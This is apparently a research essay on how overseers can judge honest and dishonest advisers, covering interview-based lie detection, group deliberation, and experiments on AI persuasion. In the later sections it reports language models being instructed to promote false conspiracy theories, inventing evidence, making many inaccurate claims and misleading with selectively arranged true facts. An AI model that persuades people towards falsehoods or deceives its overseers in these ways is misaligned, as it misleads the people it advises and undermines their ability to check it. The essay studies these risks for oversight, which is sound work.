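In *Active Deception Detection* (2014), Levine lists three things a questioner can do: gather statements that she can check against facts, use prompts that bring out signs of lying, and encourage honest admissions. Checking facts doesn't depend on how a liar looks or sounds. The number of checkable details is also some evidence of honesty. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), a meta-analysis, found that truthful people offered more details that an interviewer could verify, by about half a standard deviation. If the counts in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a judge who relied on the number of details alone,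 with the best possible cut-off, would be right about 60% of the time, and she would gain much more by checking the details.

### Making lying harder

Lying may take more mental effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and remember what he has already said. In the *cognitive approach* to lie detection, questioners try to exploit this by giving the speaker a harder task (such as telling the story in reverse order), encouraging him to say more, or asking questions he is unlikely to have prepared for.

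*A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) combined the results of such studies, 14 of which compared the cognitive approach directly with standard interviewing. Detection of lies rose from 47% with standard interviewing to 67% with the cognitive approach, and detection of truths rose from 57% to 67%. The table lists these figures alongside those for ordinary judges and for the interrogators described above.

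| Judges | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Truth advantage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judges, Bond and DePaulo | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 54% |
| Interviewers in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* | 71% | 60% | 10 points | 55% |
| Untrained trainees, Hartwig | 57% | 45% | 12 points | 56% |
| Trained trainees, Hartwig | 85% | 14% | 71 points | 85% |
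| Standard interviews, Vrij and colleagues | 57% | 53% | 4 points | 52% |
| Cognitive approach, Vrij and colleagues | 67% | 33% | 34 points | 67% |

Vrij and colleagues also report that total accuracy rose from 56% to 71%. That is higher than the 67% they give for truths and for lies separately, so the totals probably include results that the separate figures leave out.

Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection*, re-analysed the data and found a much smaller advantage. They object that the meta-analysis mixed people's judgements with classifications made by a statistical formula. They also argue that accuracy in the comparison groups was unusually low, and that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data.

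In *A re-analysis that supports our main results* (2017), Vrij and his co-authors reply that both sides found a modest improvement. They defend averaging the two kinds of result as a statistical choice. They add that the supposed link between unreliable data and high accuracy was not statistically significant in the critics' analysis (p = 0.16), although that doesn't show there was no link.

The objection about weak comparison groups seems to matter least. Replacing the 52% for standard interviews in the table with the ordinary 54% would reduce the 15-point difference by only two points. Mixing results from people and formulas is a more serious problem for predicting how well a human judge will do, because a formula can find a pattern in the answers that the listener would never notice.

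*Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) examined only human judgements. Average accuracy was 60%, falling to 55% after a correction for publication bias, with a margin of error that includes chance. Observers who knew which signs to look for were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for those the researchers had not told. The critics therefore have the stronger case on average human accuracy, but the approach may still work when the judge knows how to use the signs it draws out.

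Mac Giolla and Luke warn that the studies behind the 76% varied widely, showed signs of publication bias and rarely tested what happens when liars prepare for the method. Telling observers which signs to look for can also mislead them. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (2024), observers judged either one truthful speaker or one lying speaker. Telling them to look for detail cut the share who caught the liar from 43% to 23%. The size of that drop means little because there was only one liar, but it shows that a sign that works on average can help a liar who tells a detailed story.

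It is also unclear whether mental effort is what makes the approach work. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues) combined 21 studies that timed people's answers. People were consistently slower to lie than to tell the truth, but the researchers found no evidence that adding mental load widened the gap. In *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load*, Brennan and Hutchison (2026) found no association between mental load and anything else they measured, including how well they could detect the lies.

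*A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (Neequaye, 2022) reviewed 24 publications and found that researchers reuse the same justifications for cognitive load theory without settling on one, which makes it hard to design a test that could refute the theory. Getting speakers to say more, or asking for checkable details, could still help for reasons other than cognitive load.

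Unexpected questions have a mixed record too. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, they did not enable interviewers to judge accurately who was lying, though interviewers who reported relying more on the content of the answers tended to be more accurate.

### What questioning does to honest people

A method that makes lying harder can also make telling the truth harder. In *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, speakers described their plans, some truthfully and some not. Observers were less likely to believe truthful speakers who had to give their account in reverse order, and in the first experiment their accuracy was below chance. A speaker's account can be halting because he is lying or simply because the task is hard.

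Honest people also tend not to protect themselves against being misread, so a questioner who misjudges them will get little help in correcting the mistake. In Hartwig's study, 81% of the truthful suspects who faced untrained interrogators thought they had been believed, but only 57% had been. Asked how they had tried to appear truthful, they mostly said they had just told it as it happened.

Pressure can change the testimony itself. Zajac and Hayne (2003) found that children under cross-examination changed answers that had been correct, and Valentine and Maras (2011) found the same in adults. If an honest adviser gives up a true answer because somebody challenged it, even a good judge no longer has that answer to accept. A retraction under pressure is therefore weak evidence that the first answer was wrong, unless the adviser also gives a reason that the judge can check.

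In the extreme case, an innocent person confesses. Meissner and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis compared *accusatorial* interviews, in which the questioner presumes guilt and presses for a confession, with *information-gathering* interviews, in which the questioner asks open questions without presuming guilt. In laboratory experiments, accusatorial methods increased both true and false confessions, while information-gathering methods increased only true ones.

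Levine's 2013 experiment looks more favourable to pressure. When interviewers claimed to have evidence that did not exist, the confession rate was 80%, compared with 20% for questioning without accusations, and nobody confessed falsely. But one experiment without a false confession can't show that the tactic is safe, especially since false confessions may be rare and a suspect in a real case has much more to fear. Bluffing also differs from strategic use of evidence, in which the questioner conceals a real fact instead of inventing one.

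British police put less pressure on suspects after the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, which took effect in 1986 and led to the tape-recording of interviews. Hartwig cites observations that officers used 165 persuasive tactics in 60 interrogations in 1979 and 42 in 68 interrogations in 1986. Many officers believed that confessions had fallen as a result. In one large study from before the Act, 61% of suspects confessed or made some admission, and a later study found 59%. Other studies found lower rates after the Act, 46% and 55%, but they included more serious cases, in which suspects confess less often anyway. These figures don't show how many confessions were true.

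## Deliberation: discussion among people who each judge for themselves

Jurors and committee members each have to decide what is true, and each advises the others. In an interrogation, one person knows the truth and may be hiding it, but no juror or committee member knows it for certain, so any benefit of talking has to come from what they do with one another's facts and arguments.

### Why arguing might favour the truth

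Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* that reasoning serves mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments that others produce. They use this *argumentative theory* to explain why people who reason alone often end up with worse beliefs, even though most people think of reasoning as a way to reach better ones. People producing an argument look for reasons on their own side and tend to settle for the first one that will do. Listeners have to be more careful, because the argument may lead them to accept something false.

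On this theory, a person alone will mostly collect support for her first guess. A group whose members disagree should do better, because someone has a motive to find the flaws in each argument. In a later review, Mercier argues that results improve as opinions conflict more, since people then evaluate arguments more and produce them less. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, the members also need common incentives. A dishonest adviser and his questioner don't have them, so the theory gives much less reason to expect good results from their exchange.

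Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but objects that people have since used it for private reflection and decisions. This objection does not undermine the prediction about groups, which requires only that people judge other people's arguments better than they produce their own, whatever the evolutionary reason.

### A card puzzle that groups can solve

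The best-known test uses the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. In a common version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other".

Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. The A could have an odd number on its back, and the 7 could have a vowel, so the answer is A and 7. The K doesn't matter because the rule is about vowels, and the 4 can't break the rule whatever letter is on its back. Most people instead choose the A alone, or the A and the 4.

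Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 70% to 80% of students solved the task when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of students working alone. Later experiments found smaller but still large differences, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argument*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how individuals and groups would do on the task, and even specialists underestimated how much discussion would help.

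Voting could not have produced these results. Suppose each of five people has a 15% chance of solving the task alone. A majority vote would be right about 3% of the time, because at least three of the five would have to find the answer independently. If one person who has the answer can always convince the rest, the group succeeds whenever at least one member does, with probability

1 − (1 − 0.15)^5 ≈ 56%.

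Psychologists call this pattern *truth wins*. The groups in the 1998 experiment did even better than this pattern predicts, so some of them probably worked out an answer that no member had brought to the discussion.

### Good arguments or confident speakers

The members with the right answer might have persuaded the others simply because they sounded sure of it. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested written arguments without the speaker present. Each participant first answered one of three similar problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the participant must give the price of the ball. (Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5.) Each participant then read a short argument by an earlier participant, with no phrases such as "it's obvious".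 People who were wrong and read a correct argument switched in 18 of 40 cases, while people who were right and read an incorrect argument switched in none of 35.

A larger experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. One written argument persuaded 39% of the 166 people who had given that answer. Those who had been most confident in it were no less likely to change their minds.

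None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle gave in to an argument for the wrong answer. This zero acceptance rate may not apply to overseers, because these people already understood the problem and an overseer often won't. In a control experiment closer to an overseer's situation, the researchers changed the question so that the correct answer became "cannot be determined", which people could reach by intuition. They then showed participants the same argument for "yes", now invalid, next to an argument for the right answer. Only one of 26 people with the right answer abandoned it.

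Next, Trouche and colleagues had students discuss the puzzle face to face in groups of three to five. Eleven groups had at least one member who had already solved it, and all eleven adopted the right answer, although in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. Three more groups solved it even though no member had done so beforehand. But fewer students learned to solve the puzzle than agreed on its answer. Of the 55 students in groups that reached the right answer, 31 could then solve two new versions alone.

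Confidence can still mislead a group. The same paper describes an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs solved easy math problems. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right, but also in 7 of the 12 where it was wrong.

People also need to hear the reasons for an answer. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier compared large groups in which people could argue with each other and large groups in which they could only show each other their answers. The counter-intuitive right answer to a reasoning problem spread when people could argue, but it spread little or not at all when they could only see answers.

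### What has to hold for the truth to win

Discussion reliably favours the right answer when somebody who has found it can show the others that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) call a problem *demonstrable* when this is possible, and they list four conditions. The group must agree on the concepts or rules that settle the question, and it must have enough information. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise a correct solution. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

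Even a problem with a provable answer can fail one of these conditions for a particular group. Trouche and colleagues gave ten-year-olds a puzzle about a collector who trades the same stamp several times. In 13 groups, at least one child had solved it, but only eight of those groups adopted the right answer, compared with 14 of 15 such groups on the other two arithmetic puzzles. On the stamp puzzle, the children's confidence predicted the group's answer about as well as their correctness did. The researchers suggest that children who understood the puzzle found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

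### Facts that never reach the table

Sometimes a group's members together have enough information to find the answer, but no single member does. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. Suppose a job candidate has eight strengths and four weaknesses. Each of four committee members knows all four weaknesses but only two of the strengths, and no two members know the same strength. Each member therefore thinks the candidate is weak, even though the committee's combined information shows a strong one.

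Stasser and Titus (1985) gave groups of four students a problem of this kind, a choice among three candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information about his strengths among the members, at most about a quarter of groups did.

Shared facts are more likely to come up in discussion by chance alone. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 1 − 0.7^4 = 76% of the time. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups discussed much more of the information everyone already had than of the information only one member had. These groups were also eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which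 everyone had all the facts.

Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still fail if they shared every relevant fact, because members weigh new facts in favour of their first preference. This fits poorly with the argumentative theory, which implies that people are fairly good at evaluating what others tell them. However, a single fact about a candidate is easier to discount than a complete proof about the cards.

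### When discussion beats a vote

A group can also combine its members' judgements without discussion, by averaging them or taking a majority vote. These methods work because independent errors tend to cancel out. Mercier and Claidière (2021) point out in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that discussion tends to make opinions less independent and less diverse, so it has to add enough accuracy to make up for that loss.

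Burdea and Woon (2025) measured both effects in *Getting it right*. Groups of five students voted on whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. Some groups voted immediately, and others could first chat by text for up to three minutes. Overall, chat raised the share of correct group decisions from 53% to 60%, but the effect depended on how often people were right beforehand. The last column of the table shows how often a majority of five would be right if the votes cast after the chat were independent and equally accurate.

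| Statements | Correct individual votes, without and with chat | Correct group decisions, without chat | Correct group decisions, with chat | Expected with chat if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% and 81% | 92% | 83% | 95% |
| Medium | 52% and 57% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| Hard | 33% and 44% | 22% | 44% | 39% |

On easy statements, individual votes were slightly more accurate after the chat, but group decisions became worse. Mistaken members were usually outnumbered without discussion, but discussion made members of the same group tend to be right or wrong together. On hard statements, most people began with the wrong answer, so group votes without discussion were wrong even more often than individual votes. Chat doubled the groups' success rate, but only to 44%, worse than a coin toss. The researchers divided the statements by difficulty after the fact, using participants'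 own first beliefs, so the pattern is exploratory. An overseer also won't know in advance whether her question is one that most people get wrong.

Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students to estimate answers to questions about geography and crime statistics, and let them revise their answers several times. When students saw other people's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. The students could not explain their estimates to each other, so the experiment shows what happens when people copy numbers but provides little evidence about discussion.

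Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018), who asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute to talk and agree on a joint answer. The analysis covered 280 groups. The average of just four group answers, from 20 people in total, was more accurate than the average of the 1,400 individual answers.

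Nobody in the audience could prove the height of the tower, so the right answer couldn't win by proof as it did in the card task. But people may be able to prove parts of an estimate even when they can't prove the total. One person can suggest counting storeys, and another can correct a bad guess about the height of each one. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes follow-up experiments in which researchers told some groups to break each question into smaller estimates. This reduced the groups' errors by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Individuals who used the method alone did not gain the same benefit, even when the researchers averaged their answers.

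### Catching lies and false news together

Lies are a harder case, since a group watching a speaker usually can't prove that he is lying. Klein and Epley (2015) still found that discussion helped. In their four experiments, individuals or groups of three watched videos and judged whether the speakers were telling the truth (Quartz, *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*). In the first, groups were right 61.7% of the time and individuals 53.6% (Pacific Standard, *Lie Detection Takes a Village*). In another, which used a television game show whose contestants lied for large sums of money, groups were right 53.2% of the time and individuals 48.7% (Medical Xpress, *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection*, 2015).

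Klein and Epley attribute the improvement to the discussion itself, because majority voting would not explain it. If three independent judges are each right 53.6% of the time, their majority is right only about 55% of the time, and at 48.7% the majority is slightly less accurate than a single judge. Groups improved mainly at recognising lies, accepting fewer false statements without rejecting many more true ones. Even so, a group that is right 53% of the time is a poor lie detector, far below the 85% that Hartwig's trained interrogators reached with hidden evidence.

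Other studies are less encouraging. *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals* (Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues) cites two experiments that found no advantage for groups, though one used only two speakers. In the paper's own experiment, people judged whether written holiday stories were true, read other participants' verdicts and reasons, and judged again. Accuracy rose by a few points at most, and reading more people's reasons made no clear difference. People who read one other person's reasons improved slightly more than people who read a neutral summary of the story, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Participants couldn't reply to each other, so the experiment can't show what live discussion would have added.

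In a Stanford experiment on social media posts, groups did no better than a simulated majority vote. Individuals and groups of three each judged ten posts, half of them false. The researchers simulated the votes by drawing people at random from those who had worked alone.

| Who judged | True posts accepted | False posts accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 70% | 18% | 76% |
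| Groups that discussed each post | 71% | 11% | 80% |
| Majority of three, no discussion | 77% | 10% | 84% |

The four-point difference between discussion and voting could be chance, but there is no sign that discussion helped. The result probably differs from Klein and Epley's because individuals here were already right 76% of the time, so voting worked well. Voting adds very little accuracy when individuals are close to chance, as they are at detecting lies.

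*Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026) compared discussion with thinking again alone. Students rated how true four news items seemed on a six-point scale. They then discussed two of the items in groups of three for six minutes and wrote down their reasoning about the other two alone. On false items, accuracy rose by 0.51 points after discussion and by 0.20 after solitary writing, and only the first increase was statistically significant.

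Accuracy on true items did not improve and may have fallen slightly. Across all items and both activities, the increase in accuracy was not statistically significant, so part of the benefit may have come from people becoming more suspicious of everything. The experiment used only two false items and two true ones. It gives some reason to think that other people's objections help more than a second look, but only weak evidence that discussion widens the truth advantage.

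### Four months of argument about AI risk

Long discussion between informed people can also leave their views almost unchanged. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The participants included 80 experts on such risks and related subjects and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could win prizes for persuasive ones. Neither group changed the other's views much, and at the end the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

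The institute then tried an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read each other's arguments and looked for questions that might settle the dispute. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%.

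These people had time, knowledge and a reason to listen, and many of them had probably heard the main arguments before. But neither side had an argument that the other would have to accept as decisive. Someone who solves the card task can point to the 7 and ask what would happen if there were a vowel on the back. No comparable step settles how likely a catastrophe is by 2100, and the participants disagreed even about what should count as strong evidence. Their failure to agree doesn't show that they reasoned badly, and they could have agreed on a wrong estimate.

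A team that oversees an AI will be able to settle only some questions by demonstration. If one member finds an input that crashes the AI's program, her colleagues can run it themselves, so she should be able to convince them even if they had all approved the program. If the AI predicts the effects of a policy in twenty years, nobody on the team can demonstrate whether it is right, and their agreement may only mean that they copied the most confident person. Members should write down their verdicts separately before they talk, so that they can later see whether the discussion produced a new reason or just made everyone agree.

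## Whether AI persuades more in conversation than in a single message

Members of a jury or committee can argue only from what they know, but an AI adviser can produce new facts and arguments on almost any subject within seconds, for as long as the judge keeps replying. Several research teams have tested whether this makes a conversation with an AI more persuasive than a single AI-written message. Most measured how far opinions moved, often on political questions with no agreed answer, so their results show how much an adviser can change a judge's opinion but not whether the change makes her more accurate.

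### Conversation against 200 words

The largest of these projects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), comprised three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a model instructed to win them over to one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

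Conversation moved opinions further than the message did, by 2.9 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. That works out to a shift of about 7 points from the message and about 10 from the conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The conversations also contained more material than the message. The researchers measured *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They gave the models eight persuasion strategies, and the instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, a conversation would need ten to twelve more claims than the message to account for its whole advantage. The March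 2025 version of GPT-4o made fewer than ten claims per conversation unless it was told to provide information, so the extra claims probably explain only part of the advantage. However, the rate comes from comparing strategies and may not apply when comparing conversations with single messages.

As the models became more persuasive, their claims became less accurate. Overall, an automated fact-check rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to use information and 78% when it was given other instructions. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made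 about 22 claims per conversation and roughly 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A judge still has reason to be wary of detail, because these models were often least accurate when they offered the most of it, whereas truthful people in interviews tend to offer more checkable details than liars do.

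### One message written for one reader

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested how much of a conversation's effect remains when people instead read a single message that addresses their own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory.

In one of their two experiments, with 903 Americans and GPT-5.2, some participants had a conversation about their theory, others read a single message the AI wrote for them, and a control group chatted about an unrelated subject such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100 after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 in the control group.

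After adjusting for starting beliefs, the researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The conversation may therefore have been no more persuasive than the message, or up to 72% more persuasive. About 5% of people in the conversation group dropped out before the final rating, compared with less than 1% of those who read the message. Counting everyone who dropped out as unpersuaded raises the 79% estimate to about 82%.

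The other experiment, with 1,290 participants and GPT-4, kept the conversation and changed one feature at a time. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. Neither did presenting the exchange as a debate or telling the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version, but by only 3.8 when the AI was told to avoid evidence and reasoned argument. In those conversations, the AI mostly used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling.

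Arguments and evidence therefore mattered far more than friendly conversation. The instruction removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It could also have missed fairly large effects of the other changes, because it could reliably detect a change only if it cut the standard effect by more than half.

### When interaction added nothing

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, expected interaction to help and found no sign that it did. They ran two experiments in the United States, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on how schools should handle teachers' political views. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways:

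- a single general message
- a single message adapted to the participant's background and political views
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI gave arguments
- a six-turn *motivational interview*, in which the AI asked questions to help people talk themselves into the other position, without introducing new arguments

Nearly all of these moved attitudes, typically by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with a message or chat about board games. The conversation with arguments did no better than the general message. The motivational interview often did worst, and on immigration it had no clear effect. The results from tutoring, where students learned about as much when tutors only prompted them, may therefore not apply here. Students can work out parts of a lesson from a text in front of them, but a voter who hears no new arguments may have little reason to change her mind.

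*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant difference between single messages and interactive formats (p = 0.525). It compared only eight set-ups of one kind with four of the other, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

| Study | Static version | Live version | What conversation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | A 200-word message about the issue | Two to ten turns | 41% with GPT-4o, 52% with GPT-4.5 |
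| Costello and colleagues, *Just the Facts* | One message answering the reader's own reasons | A conversation of several turns | About 27%, but anywhere from nothing to 72% |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message, general or personalised | Six turns | No detectable difference |

A modest advantage for conversation fits all three studies, although single messages did better in some of Argyle and colleagues' comparisons. If conversation added 41% to 52% to an effect of 3 percentage points, the difference would be 1.2 to 1.6 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they could have missed an advantage of that size. The range in *Just the Facts* also includes 41% and 52%.

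The studies also differ in ways that could change the size of the advantage. Argyle and colleagues' treatments lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes, while the British conversations took nine minutes. When Argyle and colleagues had an AI summarise the main argument in each treatment, the content overlapped strongly between messages and conversations, which would leave the conversations with little to add. The models differed too, and newer ones may make better use of the extra turns.

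Tailoring may matter more for some topics. A person who thinks the moon landing was faked may rely on a particular photograph, and only a reply about that photograph will answer her. But the main arguments about immigration are relevant to most people who read them. This would fit the small benefit of personalisation in the British study, where giving the model information about a participant added about 0.4 percentage points.

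None of the three studies had a yoked control, so they can't separate the effect of taking part in a conversation from the effect of getting more and better-chosen arguments.

### Persuasion towards and away from the truth

Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o without its usual safeguards could raise belief in mostly false conspiracy theories about as much as lower it. They ran three more experiments of the same kind, and the four had a total of 3,996 American participants.

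The later experiments tested standard GPT-4o, with and without an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and several newer models.

| AI adviser | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
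| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Most of these models could push people towards a false belief about as well as away from it. GPT-5.2 was the exception. Even when told to promote the theory, the model argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had allowed all four models to invent evidence.

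Telling the AI to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two thirds and left the effect of debunking almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of promotion conversations in which the AI failed to argue for the theory, often arguing against it as it listed accurate facts. But even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o.

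Belief in the theories still rose, because true facts can support a false conclusion. An adviser can leave out context or place two facts side by side to suggest a false connection, which is known as *paltering*. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting the theories raised belief by about 11 points in the experiments without the accuracy instruction and by 5 points in the one with it. A judge who fact-checks every statement can therefore still reach the wrong conclusion, so she also needs to ask what the adviser has left out.

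The accuracy instruction worked because the AI largely followed it. An overseer who suspects an AI adviser of dishonesty can't count on it to follow such an instruction. But she can test in advance whether it will argue for a falsehood when asked, using questions whose answers she knows.

Corrections worked well. After the final ratings, participants who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15 points, to about 3 points below its starting level. However, the correction came immediately, and the researchers knew that the first adviser had been trying to mislead. An overseer may learn that an adviser was misleading only after acting on its answer, or not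 at all. The correction was also an argument against the theory, so it could have lowered belief even without the first conversation.

Two results suggest that the truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the experiment with newer models, participants also wrote mock social media posts. After arguments against the theory, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised that proportion by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. Requiring an overseer to defend her verdict to colleagues might encourage the same care, though no participant had to publish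 anything.

None of this shows whether conversation, compared with static text, increases acceptance of true answers more than it increases acceptance of false ones. Measuring that requires questions with known answers and a static version of the arguments on both sides.

### How many claims, and how fast

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people to find out where AI's persuasive power comes from. They ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI moved opinions 6.0 percentage points further than the debaters did.

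Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, reviewed how much each of their conversations had changed someone's opinion, and could see what the AI would have written at any point. The gap then narrowed to 4.1 points, but the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers then limited the AI to about 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, close to the debaters' 54 words and roughly 95 seconds. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay. With them, the AI tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of less than two points either way.

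The limits also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion and the number of accurate claims for 75%, which suggests that accuracy added little. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

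This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depends on how much it can write and how quickly. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims causes the advantage, because the limits changed length, delay and content together. The shortened dialogues in *Just the Facts* seem to be counterevidence because their effect was not detectably smaller, but they still contained about two thirds of the claims (18 per conversation instead of 26).

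Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The reason matters to an overseer who is thinking of limiting how much an AI adviser can write. A limit would protect her with little downside if quantity alone impresses people, but it would also make it harder for an honest adviser to correct her if a longer list is more likely to contain the argument she needs. A limit should at least give her time to check the claims that remain.

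### Whether people argue back less

People who look for objections as they read are harder to persuade. One reason people might do less of this with an AI is that long messages that arrive instantly leave less time to think of a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility in their 2026 paper, but their follow-up survey does not support it. If that were the explanation, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders', because opinions that people change without much thought tend to change back sooner. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The share of the effect that remained was at least as large for the AI, although the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

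The other possible reason is that people lower their guard because they think a machine is neutral. This cannot be the main reason the AI beat the debaters, because the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. *Just the Facts* also cites a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which people who thought the AI was a human expert gave up conspiracy beliefs about as much as people who knew it was an AI.

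Trust in AI still makes some difference. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that belief fell about 2 points more for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. But people with fairly low trust still lowered their belief by nearly 11 points more than a control group. Reminding an overseer that her adviser is a machine, or that it is trying to persuade her, is therefore unlikely to protect her enough.

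### Paid experiments and everyday use

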